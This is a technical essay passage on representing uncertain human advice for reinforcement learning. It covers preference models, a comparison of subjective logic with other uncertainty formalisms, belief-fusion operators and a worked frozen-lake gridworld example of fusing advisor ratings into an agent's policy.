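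*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* instead scores a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the value that the person assigns to its final state:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The program learns r and V together from her choices. Her false belief about the walls then appears as a high V at the left end, and r still describes what she wants. A theorem guarantees this if some reward function expresses her preferences over complete futures, and if she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. The theorem also has a technical condition, that the starting point of those imagined futures has no lasting influence on how often each state occurs.

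The separation is possible because r counts at every step and V counts only at the end. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels, and the choice depends on r alone. In a simulation on a 5×5 grid, two artificial advisors wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The program recovered their shared reward function from either advisor's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned more slowly when the advisor's values for final states were larger, and faster when both clips in every pair ended in the same place. An engineer who doubts an advisor's map of the lake could therefore show the advisor pairs of routes that end on the same tile.

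This remedy does not carry over easily to advice about single actions. If the person judges moves by their advantage and has a false map, none of the three models recovers her goals, not even the one with the bootstrapped return. An advisor who says "moving left is good here" is judging a move this way. Her advice depends on both what she wants and what she believes about the walls, and it includes no outcome that would help the program separate the two.

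The model in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* also gives the person one fixed belief about how the environment works, so she may be mistaken but is never unsure. The paper mentions a person who is uncertain between several beliefs only as a possible extension. The model cannot represent incomparability either, because the theorem assumes a reward function.

### What uncertain decisions reveal about preferences

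Uncertainty can sometimes make a person's goals easier to learn. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study an observer who watches someone make a series of yes-or-no decisions and tries to infer how she weighs the two possible mistakes. On the lake, she might be deciding whether to drive over particular tiles. Driving onto bad ice carries a loss of c, avoiding good ice carries a loss of 1 − c, and correct decisions carry no loss. If q is the probability that a tile is sound, she minimises her expected loss by driving over it exactly when q ≥ c.

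Suppose losing the vehicle is nine times as bad as an unnecessary detour, so that c = 0.9. If every tile is obviously sound or obviously broken, she drives over the sound ones and avoids the rest, as would someone with any other value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in that case no method can determine c accurately, however many decisions the observer sees. Doubtful tiles are more informative, because if she accepts a tile with q = 0.92 and refuses one with q = 0.88, her threshold lies between those numbers.

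They also calculate how many decisions are enough. To find c within an error of ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the observer needs no more than

m = ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how often q falls close to the threshold. If q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c within 0.05 with 95% probability. If tiles near the threshold are ten times rarer, the number rises to 738. No method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

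The result extends to some people who decide badly, such as an advisor who ignores the colour of the ice but makes the best decisions she can from its thickness. The same formula holds if the observer knows what she ignores. If he has to work that out, Laidlaw and Russell show that he can still recover c under an extra smoothness condition, but the number of decisions he needs may grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

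These results concern uncertainty that the observer can already quantify. He must know how observations relate to the true state of the ice, and the person must minimise expected loss using the same probabilities. An advisor ignorant of the facts may break the first condition. Suppose her threshold c is 0.9 and the available evidence makes a tile 95% likely to be sound, but she has seen little of that evidence and puts the probability at 0.7, so she refuses to cross. An observer who assumes she shares his estimate of 0.95 will conclude that c is above 0.95, and will mistake her lack of information for a greater fear of damage.

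Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people may not minimise expected loss. An advisor who follows Ellsberg's rule might drive over a familiar tile with an estimated probability of 0.92 and refuse an unfamiliar one with the same estimate. No single value of c explains both decisions. To interpret them correctly, the observer would need to know her estimate for each tile and how much evidence she had for it.

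## Requirements for a formalism of uncertain advice, and the candidates

An engineer who asks an advisor for both an estimate and the amount of evidence behind it needs a notation that the advisor can fill in and a program can use. David and Dagenais set out four requirements for such a notation and compared subjective logic with five alternatives. They had already used subjective logic in earlier papers, so the comparison defends an existing choice.

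### The four requirements

1. **The advisor can express "I don't know" and "I'm unsure".** Both answers show epistemic uncertainty, so the notation has to record how much she knows.
2. **Belief and uncertainty stay distinct.** The notation records which way she leans and how little she knows as two separate quantities.
3. **Advice translates naturally into probability.** An agent's policy consists of probabilities, so the program needs a clear rule for converting advice into the same form.
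4. **Several advisors can give joint advice.** Merging two pieces of advice must produce another piece of advice, which the program can then merge with a third. This must also work when the advisors disagree.

The first two requirements address Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' complaint about incomplete preferences. The third addresses the complaint that engineers often leave unclear how an artificial agent should act on human preferences. David and Dagenais also value having several advisors because a joint opinion can be less uncertain than a single one.

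The crudest way to meet the first requirement is to add a special mark for "unknown", as Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic does. Jøsang (2013), who invented subjective logic, explains in the draft manuscript *Subjective Logic* why this is not enough. In Kleene's logic, "x₁ and x₂ and …" is unknown if every part is unknown, no matter how many parts there are. But a person who cannot say how a coin will land can be almost certain that it will not land heads a hundred times in a row. Similarly, an advisor who knows nothing about ten tiles can still doubt that all ten are sound. If each tile has a starting probability of 0.5 of being sound and the tiles are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is below 0.1%. To reach that conclusion, a program needs a starting probability as well as the mark.

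### One piece of advice in six notations

An advisor who has watched a vehicle try to cross a tile only once, and fail, might say "this tile is probably bad, but I have hardly seen it". Another advisor has watched 100 attempts at a different tile, 33 of which succeeded. If both advisors start by treating every success rate as equally likely, both now put the probability of a safe crossing at 1/3. A notation that meets the first two requirements has to distinguish these two cases.

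A *single probability* is a number P from 0 to 1, and the statement's negation gets 1 − P.

A *Beta distribution*, Beta(m, n), gives each success rate p a density proportional to p^(m−1) (1 − p)^(n−1).

*Dempster–Shafer theory* divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possible answers. Mass on {safe} supports a safe crossing, mass on {unsafe} supports a failure, and mass on {safe, unsafe} supports neither in particular. The belief in a set A is the total mass on sets inside A, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap A:

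Bel(A) = Σ M(B) over all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ M(B) over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

*Imprecise probability* uses a lower and an upper bound, ℓ ≤ P ≤ h, and accepts every probability between them.

*Fuzzy logic* gives a statement such as "this tile is bad" a degree of truth μ from 0 to 1. The negation has degree 1 − μ, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, and "or" takes the larger.

*Subjective logic* represents an opinion as (b, d, u, a), which are belief, disbelief, uncertainty and a base rate, with b + d + u = 1. The opinion's projected probability is P = b + au.

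| Notation | One attempt, which failed | 100 attempts, 33 safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Single probability** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Beta distribution** | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(34, 68) |
| **Dempster–Shafer** (safe, unsafe, either) | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.32, 0.66, 0.02 |
| **Imprecise probability** | 0 to 0.67 | 0.32 to 0.34 |
| **Fuzzy logic** | bad to degree 2/3 | bad to degree 2/3 |
| **Subjective logic** | (0, 0.33, 0.67, 0.5) | (0.32, 0.66, 0.02, 0.5) |

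The single probability and the fuzzy degree are the same for both advisors. The 2/3 in the fuzzy row is only an example, because a degree of truth does not measure chance. An advisor who knows a tile perfectly may call it bad to degree 0.5 because half of it is thin ice. The statement "this tile is bad and not bad" then has degree 0.5, but its probability is 0.

David and Dagenais conclude that subjective logic suits uncertain advice and that each alternative falls short on at least one requirement. They consider Dempster–Shafer theory the strongest alternative. It can express complete or partial ignorance, but they say it translates into probability only approximately and its single combination rule only partly supports multiple advisors.

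They accept that Beta distributions and Bayesian probability are fully compatible with probability. They object that both represent uncertainty by a variance, which in their view accounts for missing knowledge only partially at best and does not separate belief from uncertainty. They also find the support for merging advice limited.

Imprecise probability represents uncertainty by the width of an interval, but they point out that the width can also be part of what the advisor believes. An advisor who says "between 0.2 and 0.6" may know little, or may know that the chance varies between those values during the day. They reject fuzzy logic because degrees of truth do not express partial knowledge and must be interpreted before they can be used as probabilities.

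### Opinions and the evidence behind them

Few advisors think in shares of belief and disbelief, but Jøsang also shows how to obtain an opinion by counting. If r observations support a statement and s count against it, then

b = r/(r + s + 2)

d = s/(r + s + 2)

u = 2/(r + s + 2)

An advisor who has watched four crossings, three of them safe, has r = 3 and s = 1. That gives b = 1/2, d = 1/6 and u = 1/3. With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability is 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 2/3.

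The same counts define the distribution Beta(r + 2a, s + 2(1 − a)), which here is Beta(4, 2). Its mean is 4/6 = 2/3, the same as the projected probability. The two always agree because b + au = (r + 2a)/(r + s + 2).

The 2 in these formulas is a convention, chosen so that an advisor with no evidence and a base rate of 0.5 gets the uniform distribution Beta(1, 1). A larger constant would make u fall more slowly as evidence came in.

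With no observations, the opinion is vacuous, (0, 0, 1, a), and the projected probability equals the base rate. Jøsang gives the example of a doctor who has no evidence yet about whether a new patient carries a certain infection. A base rate of 0.5 would imply an even chance of infection. If hospital statistics show that 1% of the population has it, the doctor can set the base rate to 0.01 and keep u at 1.

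A dogmatic opinion, with u = 0, is an ordinary probability, and the counting formula reaches it only after infinitely many observations. Jøsang says that expressing no doubt can seem arrogant when the notation allows doubt. He still considers zero uncertainty natural for a probability of 0.5 that a fair coin lands heads, but he would add considerable uncertainty to the same probability that a particular solar system has a planet with life.

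The counting formula suits repeated crossings better than fixed facts. One close look can settle whether a tile is a hole, but if the program counts that look as one observation, the uncertainty u is still 2/3.

Opinions can also cover questions with more than two answers and place belief on a group of answers. Suppose an advisor thinks the best move is down or right but cannot say which. She might put a belief of 0.6 on the pair and leave 0.4 uncommitted. With a base rate of 0.25 for each move, down and right each get 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4, while left and up each get 0.1. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018) call belief of this kind "vagueness" and the uncommitted share "vacuity". They also define "dissonance", which arises from belief in conflicting answers. David and Dagenais use only the simplest kind of opinion, about whether one statement is true.

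### Merging two opinions

Suppose two advisors each report three safe crossings out of four, so both have the opinion (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). The right joint opinion depends on whether they watched the same crossings.

If they watched different ones, the program should add the counts, giving r = 6 and s = 2. This method, called *cumulative fusion*, lowers the uncertainty to 0.2. *Categories of Belief Fusion* (Jøsang, 2018) gives the example of separate fingerprint, voice and face sensors that identify the same person.

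If they watched the same four crossings, adding their counts would count every crossing twice. *Averaging fusion* takes the mean of the counts instead, so combining two equal opinions gives the same opinion. Jøsang's example is a jury whose members all observed the same trial.

*Weighted fusion* also assumes shared evidence, but gives more weight to advisors who are less uncertain. It differs most from averaging when one advisor has seen nothing. Her vacuous opinion raises the joint uncertainty under averaging but has no effect under weighted fusion. Jøsang recommends weighted fusion for a panel of experts, such as doctors, where those without evidence defer to the others.

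*Constraint fusion* is meant for people who have made up their minds and will not compromise, such as friends looking for a film they all accept. It also suits hints from sources that are certain to be right.

The table shows the program's results for merging the opinion (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) with an identical opinion and with a vacuous one. All the opinions have a base rate of 0.5.

| Operator | With an identical opinion | With a vacuous opinion |
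|---|---|---|
| **Cumulative** | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | unchanged |
| **Averaging** | unchanged | (0.375, 0.125, 0.50) |
| **Weighted** | unchanged | unchanged |
| **Constraint** | (0.70, 0.17, 0.13) | unchanged |

Constraint fusion reduces the uncertainty more than adding the counts does. Its result corresponds to 13 crossings under the counting formula, although the two advisors watched at most eight. A program that uses it to pool observations will therefore overstate the evidence.

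Jøsang uses these differences to help the analyst choose an operator. He suggests constraint fusion if the program should not be able to merge flatly contradictory opinions. If two equal opinions should not give the same opinion back, cumulative fusion is probably right. If they should, the choice between averaging and weighted fusion depends on whether a vacuous opinion should affect the result. Jøsang, Costa and Blasch had already argued in *Determining Model Correctness for Situations of Belief Fusion* (2013) that no single operator suits every situation. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) also lists "consensus & compromise fusion" and likewise notes that applications differ in how far their sources depend on the same evidence.

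### Dempster's rule and the two doctors

Constraint fusion extends *Dempster's rule*, the standard way to combine two sources in Dempster–Shafer theory. The rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the answers that the two sets share. If the sets share no answer, the product counts as conflict, K. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest:

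M(A) = Σ M₁(B) M₂(C) / (1 − K) over all B ∩ C = A

K = Σ M₁(B) M₂(C) over all B ∩ C = ∅

Lotfi Zadeh published a well-known counterexample to Dempster's rule in 1984. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the product of its two masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 = 0.0001 and makes the tumour certain, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

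Jøsang replies that the rule is sound but does not fit this situation. He applies the same numbers to two friends, Alice and Bob, choosing between three films. Alice strongly prefers the first film and Bob the third, but each would just about accept the second, so they see that one together. For the diagnoses he recommends weighted fusion. Since neither doctor expresses any uncertainty, this reduces to a plain average, which gives 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for the tumour.

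Another reply is to keep the rule but question the inputs. The first doctor gives concussion no mass and the second gives meningitis none, so if both were infallible, only a tumour would be possible. If instead the program gives each doctor's opinion 90% weight and moves the other 10% of the mass to "any of the three", Dempster's rule gives about 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.01 to the tumour and 0.05 to "any of the three". This result is sensible, but somebody has to decide how far to trust each doctor.

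When two sources share no answer, K is 1 and the rule divides by zero. Constraint fusion also gives no joint opinion when one advisor is certain that a tile is safe, (1, 0, 0), and another is certain that it is unsafe, (0, 1, 0). Changing the first opinion slightly, to (0.99, 0.01, 0), makes the joint opinion (0, 1, 0), complete certainty that the tile is unsafe.

Jøsang considers the missing result correct for the friends, since people who have no film in common will not go to the cinema together. He is less satisfied with it in another example, where two distant base stations detect the same mobile phone at the same moment. Constraint fusion gives no location, but an analyst could reasonably think that the phone is probably near one of the stations and that the system may have a fault. A learning agent is more like the analyst, because it has to choose a move even when its advisors contradict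 each other. Constraint fusion, which David and Dagenais chose, therefore does not fully meet their fourth requirement.

### Do the verdicts hold up?

The verdict on the Beta distribution is the most doubtful one. For a given base rate, every opinion with u above 0 corresponds to exactly one Beta distribution, and a program can convert it back:

u = 2/(m + n)

b = (m − 2a)/(m + n)

d = (n − 2(1 − a))/(m + n)

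For Beta(4, 2) with a = 0.5, these formulas give (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). Every Beta distribution that comes from counting observations has a matching opinion, but some others do not. Beta(0.5, 0.5), for example, would need a negative belief.

David and Dagenais are right that variance does not separate belief from uncertainty, since it can rise even as evidence accumulates. The sum m + n does not have this defect. Since u is 2 divided by that sum, m + n should count as a separate record of uncertainty if u does.

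The same equivalence undermines the complaint about several advisors, because adding the counts behind two Beta distributions performs cumulative fusion and averaging them performs averaging fusion. Jøsang considers the equivalence a strength of subjective logic because analysts can apply the logic's operators to distributions and Bayesian methods to opinions.

Opinions still have two practical advantages. First, they store the base rate separately, which a bare Beta distribution does not. Beta(2.5, 1.5) could come from a base rate of 0.25 and two safe crossings, or from a base rate of 0.75, one safe crossing and one failure. If the engineer later finds that the base rate was wrong, he can correct the opinion without losing the evidence. A programmer who stored r, s and a could do the same. Second, opinions include ordinary probabilities as the case u = 0, which David and Dagenais need in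 order to put the agent's policy in the same form as the advice.

The verdict on Bayesian probability is correct when a Bayesian reports only a single probability. A yes-or-no statement with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which adds no information beyond p. But a Bayesian can instead report a Beta distribution over p, so the two rows of the comparison describe two ways of using the same theory.

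The objection about probability is fair to Dempster–Shafer theory, but the theory lacks only a base rate, which is less than the comparison suggests. Jøsang calls its masses technically equivalent to the belief and uncertainty of an opinion, although he interprets them differently. For a yes-or-no statement, b is the mass on "yes", d the mass on "no" and u the mass on both together. The masses are usually converted to a *pignistic* probability, which divides uncommitted mass equally among the answers. For the advisor who has watched one failed attempt, this gives 1/3, the same as an opinion with a base rate of 0.5. With a base rate of 0.25, the opinion gives 1/6, but the pignistic probability is still 1/3.

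David and Dagenais rate the theory lower for its combination rule, which is harder to understand because their own method relies on an extension of that rule. For two advisors and one yes-or-no statement, Dempster's rule and constraint fusion produce the same values of b, d and u.

Imprecise probability can also represent every part of an opinion except the base rate. Setting b = ℓ, d = 1 − h and u = h − ℓ turns the interval from 0 to 0.67 into (0, 0.33, 0.67). The opinion's projected probability always lies within this interval, and the base rate determines where. If the interval's width is ambiguous, so is u, for the same reason, and a form could remove the ambiguity in both cases by telling the advisor what the number means.

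The two notations do differ when a program compares tiles. In the example above, one tile's interval runs from 0 to 0.67 and the other's from 0.32 to 0.34. The intervals overlap, so a program can leave the tiles unranked. Both opinions project to 1/3, so a program that compares projected probabilities will record a tie.

The conclusion about fuzzy logic holds, at least for a single degree of truth. Subjective logic meets the first three requirements, and it meets the fourth if the engineer picks a suitable operator. But the comparison does not show that subjective logic can express anything about an advisor's evidence that a Beta distribution with a recorded base rate cannot.

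### Ignorance about a statement, incomparability between options

A deeper problem with the first two requirements is that their stated reason is incomplete preferences, while an opinion's u measures missing evidence about whether a statement is true. For example, the advisor who cannot rank the 22-move route against the 34-move route is not missing any evidence.

Suppose she is asked whether taking the fast route is beneficial and answers with u = 1, because that is the closest option on the form to "I can't rank them". The program will treat her answer as uncertainty that more evidence would resolve. Under cumulative, weighted or constraint fusion, any other advisor's opinion replaces hers completely. If a passer-by who has seen one vehicle use the fast route safely contributes (1/3, 0, 2/3), that becomes the fused opinion, although seeing another safe crossing wouldn't help the first advisor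 decide how much safety to give up for speed.

Jøsang also uses the vacuous opinion (u = 1) to represent indifference, as in his example "I'm indifferent about x, y and z". This is harmless when friends choose a film, because a friend who is indifferent and one who knows nothing about the films may both leave the choice to the others. It matters more for the two routes, where indifference and incomparability are different states.

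Subjective logic can record incomparability if the engineer asks about the right statements. He needs one opinion on "the fast route is at least as good as the safe one" and another on the reverse:

| Her state | "Fast is at least as good as safe" | "Safe is at least as good as fast" |
|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent** | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| **Cannot rank them** | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| **Does not know the facts** | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

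In the second row she is certain that both statements are false, so u is zero. The pair of statements makes the record possible, and ordinary probabilities would work nearly as well. With a base rate of 0.5, the three rows become (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which are still different. David and Dagenais ask for advice on one tile at a time, so their form cannot express either statement.

Even when an opinion contains a partial ranking, converting the opinion to probabilities can erase that ranking. Another of Jøsang's examples is "I prefer x or y, but z is also acceptable". He puts a belief of 0.6 on the pair x and y and 0.3 on z, and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, with equal base rates. The projected probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1/3 = 1/3 for each of x and y, and 0.3 + 0.1/3 = 1/3 for z. An agent that used these probabilities as its policy would choose all three equally often.

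Among the six candidates, imprecise probability has the closest established link to incomplete preferences, through Truman Bewley's model, which uses a set of probabilities. The candidates don't include the representations that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for incompleteness, such as vector-valued utilities and CP-nets. The requirements are reasonable for an advisor who has never seen the far corner of the lake, but they don't help an advisor who cannot choose between speed and safety.

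A similar gap affects the fourth requirement. Two advisors may disagree because they have seen different stretches of ice, and pooling their evidence then brings the program closer to the facts. They may also agree on every fact but disagree about how much a damaged vehicle matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to simply aggregating preferences in cases like this, because it overlooks how contested and plural human values are. They favour standards that the people concerned could agree on. A fusion operator takes the same four numbers for both kinds of disagreement, so it cannot distinguish them.

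### What the list leaves out

None of the four requirements concerns *elicitation*, the task of getting the numbers from a person. Dagenais and David acknowledged in 2024 that this is difficult and described two existing approaches. Permissive methods let the user set the numbers, usually without explaining when or how. Restrictive methods calculate them from outside measures, which removes much of an opinion's subjectivity. Dagenais and David's own method takes a rating from the advisor and calculates the other numbers. Jøsang mentions a simpler aid, a table that converts everyday phrases into opinions. An advisor could then choose "probably bad, hardly seen" from a menu, although someone would still have to decide which numbers that phrase stands for.

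The list does not include *calibration* either. If an advisor reports u = 1/3, her opinion has the weight of four observations, so it should be about as reliable as one from someone who has watched four crossings. An overconfident advisor who reports u = 0 for every tile satisfies all four requirements. A program could check her opinions against what the agent later finds and adjust its trust in her. Dagenais and David describe a related 2022 system by Guo and colleagues that uses subjective logic to represent the agent's trust in each human trainer and updates that trust after using the trainer's feedback.

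The list also omits any record of which advisors share evidence, although a program needs one to choose between cumulative and averaging fusion.

The largest omission is a *decision rule* that uses the uncertainty. The third requirement covers only translation into a probability, which is 1/3 for both the tile with one recorded attempt and the tile with 100. An agent that receives only this number cannot tell which tile is worth an early trial with a replaceable vehicle. An engineer who wanted such a rule could start from Jøsang's book *Subjective Logic* (2016), which covers decision-making under vagueness and uncertainty.

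## From a piece of advice to a changed policy

The advisor in the bottom-left corner of the 4×4 lake wants to warn the vehicle about the hole at [1, 1] and point it towards the goal at [3, 3]. Both tiles are three moves from her. David and Dagenais use a fixed series of steps to turn such advice into new action probabilities. The advisor does only the first step, rating a tile, and a program does the rest before the agent makes its first move.

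### A rating instead of four numbers

The advisor writes only a location and a rating from −2 to 2, instead of filling in an opinion. She uses a small *domain-specific language*, a notation designed for one kind of problem. Her two hints are "[1,1], -2" and "[3,3], +2". She needs to know the lake but not the mathematics. David and Dagenais would eventually like to replace the ratings with words such as "hazardous" and "beneficial". Each new problem needs its own language, which they hope software will one day generate.

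The language has no way to say "I'm not sure", so the program gets her uncertainty from another source.

The 2026 manuscript is inconsistent about the order of coordinates in this notation. It gives "[3,0], -1" for a tile of safe ice near some holes, which is correct if the column comes first. But its worked calculation puts the row first, which makes [3, 0] a hole in the opposite corner. The order doesn't affect the two tiles in the example, [1, 1] and [3, 3].

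### Distance as a measure of ignorance

An advisor can set the uncertainty u by hand, but David and Dagenais recommend calculating it, for example from distance:

u = (δ / δ_max) × u_max

Here δ is the distance from the advisor to the tile, δ_max is the largest distance on the map, and u_max is the highest uncertainty allowed. Distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between two tiles. The hole at [1, 1] is two rows up and one column across from the advisor, so its distance is 3. The largest distance is 6 and u_max is 1, so u = 3/6 = 0.5. The goal is three columns across, which also gives 0.5.

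An engineer can make the uncertainty rise faster by choosing a threshold τ between 0 and 1:

u = (1/τ) × (δ / δ_max) × u_max if δ ≤ τ × δ_max

u = u_max if δ > τ × δ_max

With τ = 0.5, the uncertainty is 1/3 at a distance of one move, 2/3 at two, and 1 at three or more, so the program would ignore both of the advisor's hints. The engineer's choice of τ can therefore matter more than what the advisor writes.

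When a problem isn't set on a grid, somebody has to define distance. David and Dagenais mention a mechanical engineer judging an electro-mechanical design, part of which lies outside her field. Distance could then measure how much a component differs from those she usually works on, or how much a proposed design differs from one she knows well.

Distance, however it is defined, is only a guess about what an advisor knows. An advisor with an accurate map may know the far corner as well as her own tile, and one in fog may not know what is next to her. David and Dagenais also describe advisors who are good at recognising holes but not goals. The formula cannot represent this kind of expertise because it assigns the same uncertainty to a hole and a goal that are equally far away. An engineer would need a separate rule for each type of tile.

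### From the rating to an opinion

The program sets the base rate to 1 divided by the number of actions, which is 0.25 on the lake. It then divides the remaining weight, 1 − u, between belief and disbelief according to the rating's position j on a scale of n ratings:

b = (j − 1)/(n − 1) × (1 − u)

d = (1 − u) − b

The scale has five ratings, so −2 is in position 1 and +2 is in position 5. With u = 0.5, the advice about the hole becomes

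b = 0/4 × 0.5 = 0

d = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

and the full opinion (b, d, u, a) is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25). The advice about the goal becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.25).

These formulas assume the ratings are evenly spaced. If the advisor thinks of −1 as "slightly awkward" and −2 as "fatal", the program will still place −1 halfway between −2 and neutral.

She is judging whether a tile is beneficial, but the base rate of 0.25 is the probability that an untrained agent picks a particular action. The mismatch is harmless in this procedure because the base rate doesn't affect the final probabilities.

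### Finding the moves that lead to the tile

The advice concerns a tile, but the policy contains probabilities for actions. The program therefore looks for every action that takes the vehicle from a neighbouring tile to the rated one. For the hole at [1, 1] there are four:

| Tile | Action that leads to [1, 1] |
|---|---|
| **[0, 1]** | down |
| **[1, 0]** | right |
| **[1, 2]** | left |
| **[2, 1]** | up |

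The only action that matters for the goal is "right" on [3, 2]. The goal is also directly below [2, 3], but that cell is a hole, so the episode ends before the vehicle can move "down" from it.

This step requires knowing which actions lead to each rated tile before the agent has tried any of them. A policy-gradient learner doesn't normally need this information, because it can improve its policy without predicting where an action leads. On a grid without slipping, the program can compute these actions from the coordinates.

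Slippery ice makes the question harder. If the vehicle can slide to either side, "left", "right" and "down" on [0, 1] may all end in the hole. David and Dagenais define neighbouring states as if each action had a single outcome, but a programmer could extend the definition to every action that might lead to the hole. All three actions would then become less likely, and the vehicle would favour "up", which keeps it against the edge and away from the hole. But this would penalise a 1% risk of falling in as heavily as a 30% risk.

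The definition also needs some repair on the ordinary lake. It defines a state's neighbours as the states that can be reached from it, but the program should use the states from which it can be reached. These are the same for two ice tiles, but no action leads out of a hole, so the definition gives the hole at [1, 1] no neighbours. It also makes a tile on the edge its own neighbour, because a move off the map leaves the vehicle in place. A high rating for [2, 0] would then make the vehicle more likely to drive left against the edge and stay there. The worked example avoids the problem with holes by using the four surrounding tiles.

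Rating tiles instead of moves causes another problem, which changing the definition would not fix. Suppose the advisor recommends [2, 1], on one of the two routes through the lake. The program makes the vehicle more likely to enter that tile from [2, 0], as she intended, but also more likely to turn back to it from [2, 2], which is closer to the goal. This is less serious than the similar problem with reward shaping, because the agent gets no reward for returning. Once it has reached the goal a few times, its own learning can outweigh the advice.

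### Merging the opinion with the policy

To combine the advice with the policy, the program first rewrites each relevant probability p as an opinion:

p → (p, 1 − p, 0, p)

An entry of 0.25 becomes (0.25, 0.75, 0, 0.25). Its uncertainty is zero, even though the untrained agent has no experience behind it.

The program then applies constraint fusion. With subscript 1 for the advice and 2 for the policy entry, the formulas are

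Harmony = b₁u₂ + b₂u₁ + b₁b₂

Conflict = b₁d₂ + b₂d₁

b = Harmony / (1 − Conflict)

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − Conflict)

d = 1 − (b + u)

a = [a₁(1 − u₁) + a₂(1 − u₂)] / (2 − u₁ − u₂)

Harmony collects the cases in which both sources support the statement, or one supports it and the other is uncommitted. Conflict collects the cases in which one supports it and the other opposes it. For the hole at [1, 1],

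Harmony = 0 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.125

Conflict = 0 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125

b = 0.125 / 0.875 ≈ 0.143

The fused uncertainty is 0.5 × 0 / 0.875 = 0, the disbelief is 0.857 and the base rate is 0.25. The same calculation applies to all four actions in the table.

David and Dagenais choose constraint fusion because the agent and the advisor form their opinions separately and because, they assume, neither will compromise. The second reason is odd for an untrained agent, which has no view to compromise on. Separate sources of evidence would normally be a reason to use cumulative fusion.

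A better reason for choosing constraint fusion is that, once the program has rewritten the policy with u = 0, it is the only one of the four operators that lets uncertain advice have an effect. An opinion with zero uncertainty has the weight of infinitely many observations, so no finite amount of evidence can change it. If the advice contains any uncertainty, cumulative, averaging and weighted fusion all return the policy entry unchanged, and "down" on [0, 1] would keep its probability of 0.25.

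Constraint fusion also allows any number of advisors, and their order doesn't matter. If a second advisor gives the same opinion about the hole, the fused belief falls from 0.143 to 0.077.

### Back to probabilities

The program converts each fused opinion to its projected probability, b + au. Since u is zero, this is simply b, and the base rate drops out. The row for [0, 1] now reads 0.25 for left, 0.143 for down, 0.25 for right and 0.25 for up. These add up to 0.893, so the program divides each of them by 0.893:

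| Tile [0, 1] | Left | Down | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the advice** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **After fusion** | 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **After normalisation** | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

For "right" on [3, 2], which leads to the goal, the numbers are

Harmony = 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25

Conflict = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.375

b = 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.40

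The row now adds up to 1.15. After normalisation, "right" has a probability of 0.348 and each of the other three has 0.217.

The other ratings fall between these two cases. The table shows the probability of a single move into a rated tile when u = 0.5 and the starting probability is 0.25.

| Rating | Opinion (b, d, u) | After fusion | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−2** | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.143 | 0.160 |
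| **−1** | (0.125, 0.375, 0.5) | 0.192 | 0.204 |
| **0** | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| **+1** | (0.375, 0.125, 0.5) | 0.318 | 0.298 |
| **+2** | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.400 | 0.348 |

A rating of 0 leaves the policy unchanged at any level of uncertainty, and so does any rating with u = 1. The policy is therefore the same whether the advisor knows that a tile is neither good nor bad or knows nothing about it.

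Normalisation also weakens the advice. Fusion lowers the probability of driving into the hole to 0.143, but normalisation raises it to 0.16. Normalisation lowers the probability of driving to the goal from 0.40 to 0.348. This happens because the program treats the four actions as separate yes-or-no statements, changes the probability of one, and then has to rescale all four probabilities to sum to 1.

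Subjective logic also allows a single opinion about all four actions. For the hole, the program could put a belief of 0.5 on "left, right or up" and leave 0.5 uncommitted. Constraint fusion would then give "down" 0.143 and the other actions 0.286 each, which already add to 1. For the goal, a belief of 0.5 on "right" would give "right" 0.40 and the other actions 0.20 each. This version would be just as easy to compute and preserve the full effect of the advice.

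Together, the two hints roughly double an untrained agent's chance of reaching the goal from the start tile, from about 1.4% to 2.9%. The chance that its first hundred episodes all fail drops from about 25% to about 5%. The agent still has to discover most of the route, because the advice changes only five of the probabilities that matter, apart from rescaling the other actions in the same rows.

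The published procedure ends with these probabilities, but the learner stores numerical preferences. A programmer therefore needs to convert the probabilities back, for instance by setting each preference to the natural logarithm of its probability. On [0, 1], the preference for "down" would then be 0.56 lower than the other three. Without this step, the next update would start from the old preferences and lose the advice.

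### How much advice is possible at u = 0.8

The first full description of the method, from 2024, illustrates very uncertain advice with an advisor whose uncertainty is u = 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to divide between belief and disbelief. According to this example, her most favourable opinion has a projected probability of 0.6 and her least favourable has 0.4, so she can only express probabilities within that range.

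These numbers do not follow from the method's own formula. With a base rate of 0.25, the two opinions give

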